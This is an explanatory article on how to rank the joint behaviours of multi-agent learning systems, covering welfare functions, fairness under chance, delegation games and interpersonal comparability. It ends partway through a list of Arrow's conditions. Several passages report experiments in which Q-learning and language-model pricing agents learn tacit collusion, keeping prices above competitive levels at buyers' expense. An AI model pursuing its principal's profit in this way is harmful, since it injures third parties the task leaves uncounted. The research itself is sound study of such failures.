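# Ranking the joint behaviours of a group of learning agents: how to define global success

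## Why a group of learners needs a ranking of its joint behaviours

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more. Such a group might route data through a communication network, steer a constellation of satellites or negotiate on behalf of human users. The group's designer, perhaps a company or a public agency, has to decide what counts as success for the whole group. This means ranking the things the agents might do together from better to worse. In most groups the agents' own rewards do not provide this ranking, and a game with two players and two moves shows why.

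### Agents, rewards and joint behaviour

An agent observes its surroundings and chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. A learner is an agent that revises its policy based on the rewards that follow its actions. When several agents act at once, the environment responds to their joint action, which is the list of all their choices. Their joint behaviour is formally a joint policy π, which consists of one policy for each agent.

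An agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. For agent i the expected return is

Jᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ],

where rᵢ(t) is the agent's reward at step t and γ, a number no greater than 1, is the discount. J and r carry the subscript i, but π does not: agent i controls only its own part of the joint policy, yet its return depends on all of it. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, define a very general version of this setting, and there too each agent's goal is to maximise its own expected return. The definition of that goal makes no mention of the group.

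Learning algorithms increase this quantity in different ways. A policy-gradient learner plays many episodes and makes an action more probable when a better-than-average return followed it. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate. All the agents are learning at once, so each is adapting to partners that are also changing. In some games the learners never settle and keep cycling. When they do settle, the natural place is an equilibrium, a joint behaviour from which no agent gains by changing its own part alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an equilibrium as the point where every agent's improvement loop has stopped at the same time.

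### Two learners and four outcomes

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists the row player's reward first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the column player cooperates with probability q. The row player then earns 3q on average by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q by defecting. Defecting earns 1 + q more, which is always at least 1, and the game is symmetric, so experience pushes both players towards defecting. If both start by cooperating half the time, each earns 2.25 per round on average. As each improves its reply to the other, they end up earning 1 each.

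Both players have lost more than half their reward by each acting to increase it. Ng and colleagues trace outcomes of this kind to what economists call an externality, a harm to others for which the agent causing it bears no penalty. In the table, switching from cooperation to defection gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. It also reduces the other player's reward by 3 or 4, a loss that is not counted in the defector's reward.

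Success for the group therefore cannot be defined as each agent doing well by its own reward. Both agents meet that standard at (1,1), since either would drop to 0 by cooperating alone. Neither meets it at (3,3), since either could gain 2 more by defecting, even though both are better off there than at (1,1).

Language models behave the same way under ordinary training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, had models from several families play this game with the same payoffs for ten rounds, and trained them by reinforcement learning on their own rewards. They relabelled the moves A and B so that the models could not just recall the textbook case. All the models began above the mutual-defection payoff and drifted down towards it. The researchers then tried Advantage Alignment, a method that pushes an agent to help its partner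 after rounds that went well for the agent and to hurt the partner after rounds that went badly. Agents built on one Qwen model averaged 2.96 per round with this method, though an occasional run was unstable, while every run without it ended at 1.0. The researchers had not changed the payoffs, but they had already decided that mutual cooperation was the better outcome and had changed the learning rule to reach it.

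The pull towards (1,1) is weaker when the game repeats and the players remember earlier rounds, because equilibria of conditional cooperation may then exist alongside constant defection. These cooperative equilibria can be hard to find. In an experiment from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), policy-gradient learners that remembered only the previous round learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation always the better move, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. However, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners playing against themselves can converge on Pavlov, a strategy that repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Self-interested learners therefore often, but not always, end at mutual defection. In either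 case, the outcome is a result of the learning process, and somebody still has to judge whether it is good.

### What the rewards settle and what they leave open

Some outcomes can be ranked with almost no judgement. The outcome (3,3) Pareto-dominates (1,1), which means it is better for someone and worse for no one. Neither (5,0) nor (1,1) Pareto-dominates the other, but we can rank them with a welfare function, a rule that turns several parties' interests into one number. If the function is total reward, (5,0) ranks higher, 5 to 2, but if it is the reward of the worse-off player, (1,1) ranks higher, 1 to 0. The payoff table gives no reason to choose one function over the other.

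Asking the agents for an equilibrium does not help either. Garrido-Merchán points out that in this game, a designer who asks for one implicitly chooses a total payoff of 2 over a total of 6. (Game theorists measure this kind of loss with the price of anarchy.) Other games have several equilibria of unequal worth, so knowing that the agents converged to an equilibrium is not enough to know how well they did. For example, suppose two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. One equilibrium pays them 2 and 1, another pays them 1 and 2, and a third, in which both randomise, pays each only two thirds.

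The difficulty largely disappears when every agent receives the same reward. Whatever raises one agent's return then raises everyone's by the same amount, and the shared return ranks all joint behaviours. Garrido-Merchán calls this the only reward structure in which the word "optimal" is unambiguous. Many of the field's standard benchmarks have this form, including the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and the card game Hanabi. The agents still have to coordinate, because several joint behaviours may be equally good and they must settle on the same one. The ranking also depends on the person who wrote the shared reward, which may not capture what that person wanted from the team.

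Zero-sum games are the opposite extreme, since one side's gain is the other's loss. The rewards add up to the same total for every joint behaviour, so the total cannot be used to rank them.

Most groups of practical interest lie in between. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' rewards partly agree and partly conflict. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a software platform for training agents in such settings, gives supply chains, joint ventures, licensing arrangements and open-source coalitions as examples. A designer could try to turn any of these groups into a team by giving every agent the sum of all the rewards. According to *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), this removes the tension that makes cooperation a problem, which is convenient if the designer permanently controls every agent but risky otherwise.

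Piche and colleagues measured the risk in a second game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players exchange messages about how much they value some coins and then propose a division. Agents trained on the summed reward earned 49.9 per round with each other, close to the maximum, while selfishly trained agents earned 27.5 among themselves. But when a summed-reward agent met a selfish one, it earned 17.5 and its opponent earned 50.6, so the training that worked well within the team left the agent open to exploitation by outsiders.

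Agents with different owners are already a practical concern. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect more and more AI assistants to act for individual users, and warn that competent assistants, each serving its own user rationally, can produce poor results collectively. Piche and colleagues describe a similar problem from 2025, when web crawlers were competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites. No crawler was tasked with keeping the sites online, and together they sent so much traffic that some of the sites went down.

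### World utility, a ranking from outside

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), a report from NASA's Ames Research Center, is an early and unusually explicit source for the idea that the ranking comes from outside the group. Wolpert and Tumer considered large systems of learners with little or no central control, and defined a "world utility" function G for the full system. G assigns one number to each possible worldline, the complete record of every component at every moment. Because G rates the whole history at once, the designer's idea of what is best cannot change halfway through.

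Only the order of G's values matters in their framework, so doubling every value would change nothing. This holds because they treat the world as deterministic. If outcomes depend on chance and a designer compares averages, the size of the differences between values matters too.

They also insisted that designers be able to rank all possible worldlines before starting work, since otherwise the task is not well defined. Taken literally, this condition is very demanding, and I doubt that any designer of a complicated system has fully met it. It is useful as a reminder that an incomplete ranking leaves part of the design problem unstated.

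Their example of a system without a built-in ranking is a national economy. People pursue their own goals, often related to personal wealth, and no world utility exists inside the system. An observer can declare one, such as average gross domestic product over time, but it is still "something defined from the outside", and another observer could choose differently. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma. If G is total reward, (3,3) ranks highest. But suppose the players are two rival shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. A competition authority that cares about customers may well rank (1,1) highest, even though the learners and their rewards are the same. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* accordingly uses the word "collusion" for what others call cooperation.

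Wolpert and Tumer asked which private utilities, the quantities that individual agents try to increase, would lead the agents to a high value of a given G. (Their proposal is an ancestor of what are now called difference rewards.) According to a companion paper, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, a system can quickly evolve to a minimum of G even if any change that benefits all the agents also raises G. In the prisoner's dilemma with total reward as G, for example, anything that helps both players raises G, yet self-interested learners head for a total of 2, the lowest in the table.

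### Objective, metric and reward

Discussions of multi-agent systems often confuse the global objective, the metric and the individual reward. The global objective G, or world utility, is the designer's ranking of joint behaviours, written as a function in which higher is better. A metric is a quantity that someone can compute from observations and that stands in for G. The individual reward, or private utility, is the signal that one learner trains on. Some of the confusion probably arises because one number often serves as all three in textbook problems with a single agent.

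Bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, are an example of how the global objective, the metric and the individual reward can differ. Before 2007, some drivers in the city earned a sum for each passenger and others earned a fixed wage. Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz (2015), in *The War for the Fare*, compared the two pay systems on similar routes. Suppose the transport authority's global objective is for people to travel quickly and safely, and its metric is the average time passengers wait at a stop. The individual reward is the driver's pay.

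A metric differs from the objective in what it leaves out. Passengers waited 13% less under per-passenger pay, but there were 67% more accidents per kilometre. An authority that measured only waiting times would have seen an improvement while the roads became more dangerous. The comparison was not a randomised trial, and some of the difference may come from the companies or the drivers, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to those alone.

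The gap between metric and reward is of a different kind. No driver earned anything for shortening the average wait. A driver on per-passenger pay earned more by reaching the waiting passengers before the next bus did. As a side effect, this kept buses from bunching together, which shortened waits. The same pay also rewarded racing a rival to a crowded stop, which can shift fares from one driver to another without adding any passengers. Timing was so valuable that people known as "sapos" stood at bus stops, wrote down arrival times and sold the information to the drivers who came next, according to *The War for the Fare*, an earlier working paper by Johnson, Reiley and Munoz (2005).

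Paying drivers a fixed wage removed their reason to race, but also their reason to keep a distance from the bus in front. On the fixed-wage routes, buses bunched more and passengers waited longer.

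## Deciding what is ranked and whose interests count

Before writing a formula for the global objective G, a designer has to decide what to rank and whose interests count. Santiago's transport authority, for example, could have judged a single journey, a day's service or several years of service, and it could have counted only the passengers or also the drivers and everyone else on the road. These choices can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees about the facts.

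### Outcomes, histories and lotteries

The simplest thing to rank is the state of the world when the episode ends. This is enough for a team of robots building a machine if only the finished machine matters. But ranking final states leaves out what happened along the way, such as a customer waiting for hours. This is one reason to rate whole histories, as Wolpert and Tumer did. When chance plays a part, a joint behaviour leads to a probability distribution over histories, and the designer also has to decide how to treat the probabilities.

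*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a task that two agents must do twice. At each stage, a controller can give the whole task to one agent, which costs that agent 10 and the other nothing, or split it, which costs each agent 8. Suppose the designer wants to keep the larger of the two agents' costs low. The designer can still apply this aim to each stage separately or to both together, and to expected or actual costs. The table gives the resulting scores, where lower is better.

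| | Each stage, expected costs | Each stage, actual costs | Both stages, expected costs | Both stages, actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Split the task both times** | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| **Agent 1 first, then agent 2** | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **A new coin toss each time** | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| **One toss decides who goes first** | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Two separate tosses give both tasks to the same agent half the time, at a cost of 20, and one task to each agent otherwise, at a cost of 10, so the average is 15. Splitting ranks first if the actual outcome of each stage has to be fair, and last if costs are counted over both stages. The four columns would agree if the designer cared only about the sum of the agents' costs, because adding and averaging give the same result in either order.

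Hall and colleagues also simulated a transit operator that divides four spare buses between a city and a suburb for a week, giving priority to whichever zone gains less from them. Equalising the zones' gains every day left both with less over the week than they could have had. Planning for expected demand nearly equalised their gains over a typical week, but left a large gap in a week when city demand was high every day. The operator could narrow that gap by basing its decisions on how much each zone had gained so far that week. How far back to count past gains is also a choice, and Hall and colleagues suggest that an allocation made ten years ago should perhaps not affect decisions today.

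### Fairness before and after the coin lands

Suppose there is one indivisible prize, worth 1 to either of two agents. The designer can either always give it to agent 1 or toss a fair coin for it. With the coin, each agent's expected payoff is 0.5, so the procedure is fair *ex ante*, before the coin is tossed. *Ex post*, once the coin has landed, one agent has 1 and the other has 0, which is as unequal as always giving the prize to agent 1.

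If the designer ranks by the worse-off agent's expected return (the ex-ante ranking), the coin toss wins by 0.5 to 0, but the two options tie at 0 if the designer ranks by what the worse-off agent actually receives (the ex-post ranking). A third option is to exchange the prize for two smaller ones worth 0.4 each, one for each agent. This comes first in the ex-post ranking, by 0.4 to 0, but the coin toss still comes first in the ex-ante ranking, by 0.5 to 0.4.

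One approach ranks histories, and the other ranks probability distributions over histories. A designer who scores each history and then averages the scores will always rank the coin toss between its two possible results, never above the better one. To prefer the toss to both "always agent 1" and "always agent 2", the designer has to rank the distributions themselves.

The case for doing so is that the loser had the same chance as the winner, which reasonably answers a complaint. One objection is that the loser still ends up with nothing. Another is that a designer who reapplies the ranking after each toss may never hand over the prize. Once the coin has landed for agent 1, handing over the prize gives expected returns of 1 and 0, while a second toss would give 0.5 and 0.5, so the designer would toss again, and the same would happen after every toss. To avoid this, the designer has to rank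 whole procedures before the first toss and then follow the chosen one to the end.

An allocation can be fair in expectation but unlikely to produce a fair result, and the reverse can also happen. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) compares two allocations, calling an allocation envy-free if no agent would rather have another's share. One was envy-free in expectation but had a probability of only 0.0099 of producing an envy-free result. The other was not envy-free in expectation but had a probability of 0.99 of producing one. A stricter designer might require every possible result to be fair. For goods that arrive one at a time, *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows that randomness does not help meet this requirement, because if a randomised procedure can guarantee it, some procedure without randomness can too.

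The two kinds of fairness differ less when decisions are repeated. If the designer tosses a coin for each of 100 prizes, the less lucky agent gets about 46 on average, close to an equal share of 50. *Prophet Inequalities Beyond Utilitarian Social Welfare* (2026) states more generally that, for a fixed number of agents, ex-post welfare approaches ex-ante welfare as the number of items grows. The distinction therefore matters most for rare, large decisions.

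### The cost of getting there

Learners may cause harm before they reach good behaviour. Hall and colleagues study one family of controllers, which adjust a system by repeatedly measuring its results, and find that welfare guarantees apply only once the system has settled into a steady state. Nothing compensates the people it treated badly before then, and if conditions keep changing, unfair effects can persist.

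Learning agents can take a long time to settle. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), pairs of simple learning algorithms sold identical goods, and all buyers chose the cheaper seller. Most pairs ended close to the competitive price. Pairs that could work out what every other price would have earned them got there within 10,000 periods, while pairs without that information needed a median of about 600,000.

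If agents set prices once an hour, 10,000 periods last a little over a year and 600,000 last 68 years. A designer who ranks only the final behaviour would overlook this difference between the markets, even though it matters to their customers.

### Whether an agent's reward is a welfare

The designer also has to decide whose interests count. The agents themselves are the obvious candidates, and researchers often define a group's welfare as the sum of its agents' returns, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. This treats an agent's return as a measure of how well things go for that agent, which is questionable when the agent is a program.

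One view is that the reward is only a training signal. Wolpert and Tumer point out that a regulator has to work with people who already have goals, whereas the designer of artificial agents controls the agents' entire "psychology". The designer chooses the rewards to raise G. If G consisted of those rewards, the designer could raise it by rewriting them. For example, adding 100 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes neither player's choices, but it raises the total at mutual defection from 2 to 202 without clearly making anyone better off. Many systems also stop receiving rewards after training.

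There are two main arguments for the opposite view. The first is that, according to some philosophers, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the preferences of whoever is living it. An agent that pursues goals flexibly may have preferences in the relevant sense, and its reward may be evidence of what they are. The second is that learning from reward is closely tied to pleasure and pain in animals, so a program that resembled animals closely enough might also have something at stake. On this view, the example of adding 100 proves less than it seems to, because numbers for human welfare have no natural zero either, and nobody concludes from this that humans have no welfare.

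The example does show that reward is an unreliable measure of an agent's welfare, even if the agent has welfare. Training may also leave an agent pursuing something other than its reward. For a Q-learner that stores a small table of numbers, the training-signal view seems much more plausible. The question is open for more capable systems, but a designer who thinks they have interests would need better evidence of those interests than the reward function.

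In most applications, an agent's reward matters for the more ordinary reason that it stands in for somebody else's interests. A pricing agent's reward, for instance, is usually its owner's profit.

### Agents and the people they act for

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study groups in which each agent acts for one person, its principal. A delegation game has two payoff tables for the same set of actions, one for the agents and one for the principals. Only the agents act, but outcomes are judged by the principals' welfare.

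Sourbut and colleagues separate control problems, between an agent and its principal, from cooperation problems among the agents. Either kind can come from conflicting preferences or a lack of skill, so they use four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How similar are the agent's preferences to its principal's? | How close does the agent come to its best response to the others? |
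| **Cooperation** | How similar are the agents' preferences to one another's? | How far do the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium, towards the best total they could reach? |

To measure alignment between an agent and its principal, the researchers rescale both sets of payoffs to a common centre and size and calculate 1 − ½‖û − u‖, where ‖û − u‖ is the distance between the principal's rescaled payoffs (û) and the agent's (u). The result is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. For alignment among the agents, they measure how far each agent's preferences are from those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total payoff.

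In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car alone on its road gets a reward of 6 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. If both cars choose the same road, each gets 3 on the autobahn or 0 on the beachfront road. The autobahn gives a car a higher reward whatever the other does, so two skilled, self-interested cars both take it and average 3, although they could average 4 by taking different roads. This is a failure of cooperation even if each car's goals match its passenger's exactly.

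Suppose the first passenger loves the view, and values the beachfront at 6 and the autobahn at 2, with the same losses from congestion. Ranked by the cars' rewards, the two ways of separating tie, with an average of 4 each. But the passengers average 6 if the first car takes the beachfront and only 2 if it takes the autobahn.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that agents with perfect scores for control and cooperation will reach an outcome that no other Pareto-dominates from the principals' point of view, though not necessarily the one with the principals' highest total payoff. For example, doubling all of one agent's rewards leaves its preferences unchanged but makes it count twice as much in the total that cooperating agents pursue. To guarantee the principals' highest total, the agents' rewards must also have the same relative sizes as the principals' payoffs.

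In simulations on small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in a small game. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from observed play, because estimating capability requires knowing what else the agents could have done.

Delegation games assign payoffs only to agents and principals, so they leave out the people who live along the beachfront road, however much traffic the cars bring them.

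### Buyers and other outsiders

Leaving people out can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten buyers each want one unit of a good that costs nothing to make. The first values it at 10, the second at 9, and so on down to 1. If competing sellers charge 1, all ten buy. The sellers earn 10, and the buyers gain 45, the difference between what the good is worth to them and what they pay. If the sellers form a cartel and charge 5, only six people buy, so the sellers earn 30 and the buyers gain 15. The cartel ranks higher if only the sellers' earnings count, but competition ranks higher if the buyers' gains are added, with a total of 55 against 45.

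The cartel ranks first by the sellers' rewards, 30 to 10, but last if everybody counts equally, 45 to 55. The total is lower by 10, which is the value of the good to the four people who no longer buy it. The six remaining buyers also pay 4 more each, which moves 24 from buyers to sellers. The designer would have to weight a seller's gain more than one and a half times as heavily as a buyer's to put the cartel first.

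A delegation game between pricing agents and the firms that own them leaves out the buyers. If the agents serve their firms faithfully and cooperate perfectly, they form the cartel, so the cartel would score well on all four of Sourbut and colleagues' measures.

The market may also affect people who neither buy nor sell. If every unit sold causes 3 of harm to the neighbours through pollution, the competitive market is worth 55 − 30 = 25 and the cartel 45 − 18 = 27, so the cartel ranks first again. A firm may reply that it is responsible only for its own agents and that protecting neighbours is a job for the law, but a public authority can hardly make that argument.

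Experiments suggest that the cartel outcome is a realistic concern. In 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* reported that Q-learning sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found the same with pairs of sellers run by GPT-4. The GPT-4 agents were told to maximise the user's long-run profit, with no mention of colluding, so they were serving their principals as asked.

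In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) extended the experiment to four sellers and to models from different companies. Each seller was a small, cheap language model with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In every period it received the last 20 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own short notes, then set a price. The sellers could not communicate. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, each in 20 runs of 200 periods, and scored the last 50 periods on an index where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

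Markets with four Claude sellers averaged 0.79 on this index, those with four Gemini sellers 0.72, and those with four DeepSeek sellers 0.24. In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing. The 20 runs averaged −0.15, a score that fierce competition could also produce. Mixing models did not significantly reduce collusion overall, though the market with one seller of each kind averaged only 0.02.

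Under Lee's demand formula, at the competitive price of 1.33, the four sellers together earn 0.33 per period and the buyers gain 1.02, for a total of 1.35. At the monopoly price of 2.05, the sellers earn 0.80 and the buyers gain 0.36, for a total of 1.16. As in the example with the ten buyers, the outcome the sellers prefer ranks lower when everyone's gains are counted. At a price of 3.00, where four of the Gemini markets got stuck, the sellers earn only 0.14 and the buyers gain 0.02, so both sides are worse off than under competition.

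How much language models collude depends heavily on the set-up. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-seller experiment with a DeepSeek model and found a weaker effect. With one prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With a prompt that mentioned the benefits of undercutting, 29% ended above the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when given the full history of their rivals' prices, and moved towards competitive prices when given only summaries of their own results. Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model, but gave every model the same kind of information, so the conclusion may not carry over to other set-ups.

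Learning sellers can sometimes benefit buyers as well as themselves. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulated an online shop where sellers also compete for advertising. It found that when searching for products took buyers a lot of effort, Q-learning sellers could charge less than fully competitive sellers and still earn more.

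## Combining individual interests into one ranking

A designer who counts only the interests of buyers and sellers can approve a change that benefits both groups without deciding how much each one matters. But most changes help some people and hurt others, and for these the designer needs a rule for weighing the gains against the losses. Below, a party is anyone whose interests the designer has decided to count, and a party's payoff is a number that measures how well a joint behaviour turns out for that party.

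### How far Pareto dominance goes

Suppose a group of agents serves three parties and could settle into any of four joint behaviours, A, B, C or D. A gives the parties payoffs of 10, 10 and 1; B gives 6 to each; C gives 9, 7 and 4; and D gives 3 to each.

Both B and C Pareto-dominate D, since all three parties do better. This ranks two of the six pairs and leaves four unranked, including A and D. Two parties get more than three times as much under A as under D, but A does not Pareto-dominate D because the third party gets 1 instead of 3.

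The more parties there are, the less often Pareto dominance can rank two options. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, the chance that one of two options dominates the other is 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n parties, which is 1 in 4 for three parties and 1 in 512 for ten. A designer with many users can use Pareto dominance to rule out some plainly wasteful behaviour, but not to decide much else.

Unanimous approval can be a poor basis for ranking joint behaviours when agents can only estimate their payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. No single set of odds would justify both preferences. Learners with conflicting estimates of a joint plan's value could likewise agree on it only because some of their estimates are wrong.

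### Sum, product and minimum

A welfare function ranks every pair. For payoffs v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, the three best-known ones are:

- **Utilitarian:** the sum, v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ
- **Nash:** the product, v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ, for positive payoffs (after the mathematician John Nash)
- **Egalitarian:** the minimum, which is the payoff of the worst-off party

| Joint behaviour | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
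|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10, 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| **B** | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 216 | **6** |
| **C** | 9, 7, 4 | 20 | **252** | 4 |
| **D** | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

A comes first by the sum, C by the product and B by the minimum. Moving from C to A costs party 3 three units and gains the others four between them, so the sum goes up. The product depends on proportions. The same move cuts party 3's payoff to a quarter, and the other parties' gains of 11% and 43% are too small to make up for it. The minimum ignores everyone but the worst-off party, so B beats C even though party 1 would get half as much again under C. (A refinement called leximin breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off party, then the third, and so on.)

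In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) illustrate the trouble with maximising a sum by imagining a delivery company whose learning agent is trained to complete as many deliveries as possible. The total rises, but service to some places gets worse. When the engineers give those places more weight, service to other places gets worse instead.

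All three functions belong to one family, the generalised means:

M = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the score is the average, which ranks options the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0, the ranking becomes the same as the product's, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the same as the minimum's. For any p below 1, shifting a little payoff from a better-off party to a worse-off one raises the score, which economists call the Pigou-Dalton principle. In the example, A ranks first when p is above about 0.78, B ranks first when p is below about −0.87, and C ranks first in between.

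The best-known argument for sums is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose the designer ranks uncertain prospects by scoring each outcome and averaging the scores, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every party is. The score must then be a weighted sum of the parties' payoffs. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) rely on this theorem in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* to justify weighted sums for AI systems that affect several people.

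The minimum violates Harsanyi's second condition. In the earlier example of tossing a coin for a single prize, both parties would be indifferent between the toss and a certain payoff of 0.5 each, but the average minimum is 0 for the toss and 0.5 for the certain payoffs. Someone who thinks the certain, equal payoffs are better will reject the condition.

Sums are also easier to train on. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, which works for a sum over parties but not for a product of the parties' totals. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household. To treat everyone fairly, it has to remember who got their favourite last week, so the best action depends on history as well as on the current state. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected product in every case, even when outcomes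 are deterministic. Their version of Q-learning, which keeps track of what each party has received so far, outperformed several weighted-sum methods in simulations.

### Changing one party's units

Now suppose an engineer multiplies party 3's rewards by ten, perhaps to make training more stable. Nothing has changed for party 3 itself.

| Joint behaviour | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
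| **A** | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1,000 | **10** |
| **B** | 6, 6, 60 | **72** | 2,160 | 6 |
| **C** | 9, 7, 40 | 56 | **2,520** | 7 |
| **D** | 3, 3, 30 | 36 | 270 | 3 |

The order by sum has changed from A, C, B, D to B, C, D, A. Option A is now last, behind an option that gives the first two parties less than a third as much. The order by minimum has changed from B, C, D, A to A, C, B, D. Only the order by product is the same, because every product is ten times larger.

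The product also has a weakness, because it depends on where zero lies. If the engineer adds 10 to party 3's original payoffs instead of multiplying them, the products become 1,100 for A, 576 for B, 882 for C and 117 for D, so A moves into first place. Every sum rises by 10, so the ranking by sum stays the same.

A designer therefore has to know which differences in the numbers are meaningful. If a factor of ten is only a change of units, a ranking that depends on it is arbitrary. But a ranking that doesn't depend on it leaves out important information if party 3 really gains ten times as much as the others.

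### What the designer can compare

In economics, the problem of interpersonal comparability is how to compare one person's welfare with another's. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, argue that the designer should choose a welfare function based on what they can compare between parties. They collect results from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, and apply them to systems such as power grids and roads.

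The results rest on two conditions. The first, the Pareto principle, requires x to rank higher than y if every party is better off under x. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ranking of x and y to depend only on the payoffs at x and y. Shilov and colleagues then ask which functions give the same ranking for all sets of numbers that carry the same information.

| Level of comparability | What the designer can compare between parties | Changes that carry no information | Permissible function |
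|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinal level** | Who is worse off, but not by how much | One increasing transformation applied to everyone | Minimum |
| **Cardinal, non-comparable** | Nothing | A separate scale and zero for each party | None, unless there is a benchmark; then the product of gains |
| **Cardinal unit** | Gains and losses | One scale for everyone, a separate zero for each party | Weighted sum |
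| **Cardinal full** | Gains, losses and levels | One scale and one zero for everyone | Average plus a term for inequality |

Under **ordinal level comparability**, the designer can tell who is worse off, but the sizes of the gaps carry no information. Taking the square root of every payoff in the original example therefore loses no information, but it changes the ranking by sum, putting C first with 7.65, ahead of B with 7.35 and A with 7.32. The ranking by minimum stays the same under any increasing transformation applied equally to every payoff.

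Hall and colleagues explain that theorists use an equity condition to exclude rankings by the median payoff or by the best-off party's payoff. Under this condition, a transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off one must never lower the outcome's rank if the two parties stay in the same order. Taking 4 from party 2 in outcome A and giving it to party 3 changes the payoffs from (10, 10, 1) to (10, 6, 5). The median falls from 10 to 6, so ranking by the median breaks the condition. Ranking by the minimum does not break it, since the minimum rises from 1 to 5.

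A weighted sum requires **cardinal unit comparability**, which means that one unit of gain counts the same for every party, though the parties' zero points may differ. Shilov and colleagues give the example of road tolls, where planners convert each driver's delay into money without accounting for the driver's income. The weights are equal if no party has a special claim. Otherwise, they can reflect ownership, priority or the number of people each party represents.

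**Cardinal full comparability.** This is the most demanding level and allows the most choice. Travel time may qualify, on the argument that everyone has 24 hours in a day. One permissible function is

(1 − γ) × average + γ × minimum,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the worst-off party. In the original example, A is first when γ is below 0.1, C when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and B when it is above 0.25. So even with perfect information about payoffs, the designer still has to choose γ, and a fairly small change in it can reverse the ranking.

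Prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for the badly off by adding up transformed payoffs, such as their square roots. It requires a meaningful zero point, because shifting everyone's payoffs by the same amount can change the ranking.

The level of comparability also limits how a designer may describe the results. Under unit comparability, "A is 5% better than C" is meaningless, because the totals of 21 and 20 depend on arbitrary zeros. Ratios of differences are meaningful. Moving from D to A raises the total by 12 and moving from D to B raises it by 9, so the first improvement is a third larger, whatever the zeros. The price of anarchy is the best total divided by the total at equilibrium, so it also depends on the zeros. It is 6/2 = 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, but adding 100 to every payoff reduces it to 206/202, or about 1.02.

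Many designers add up rewards without asking whether the units match. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants to use a sum should first collect the information that would justify it. For learning agents, this could mean finding out what a unit of each agent's reward is worth to the person it serves. (People may not answer truthfully if their answers affect the outcome.)

### Arrow's theorem and the missing yardstick

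The impossibility in the table is closely related to a famous result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In 1951 Arrow asked which rules can turn individual rankings into a group ranking. He proved that, with at least three options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and free of cycles.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
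- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
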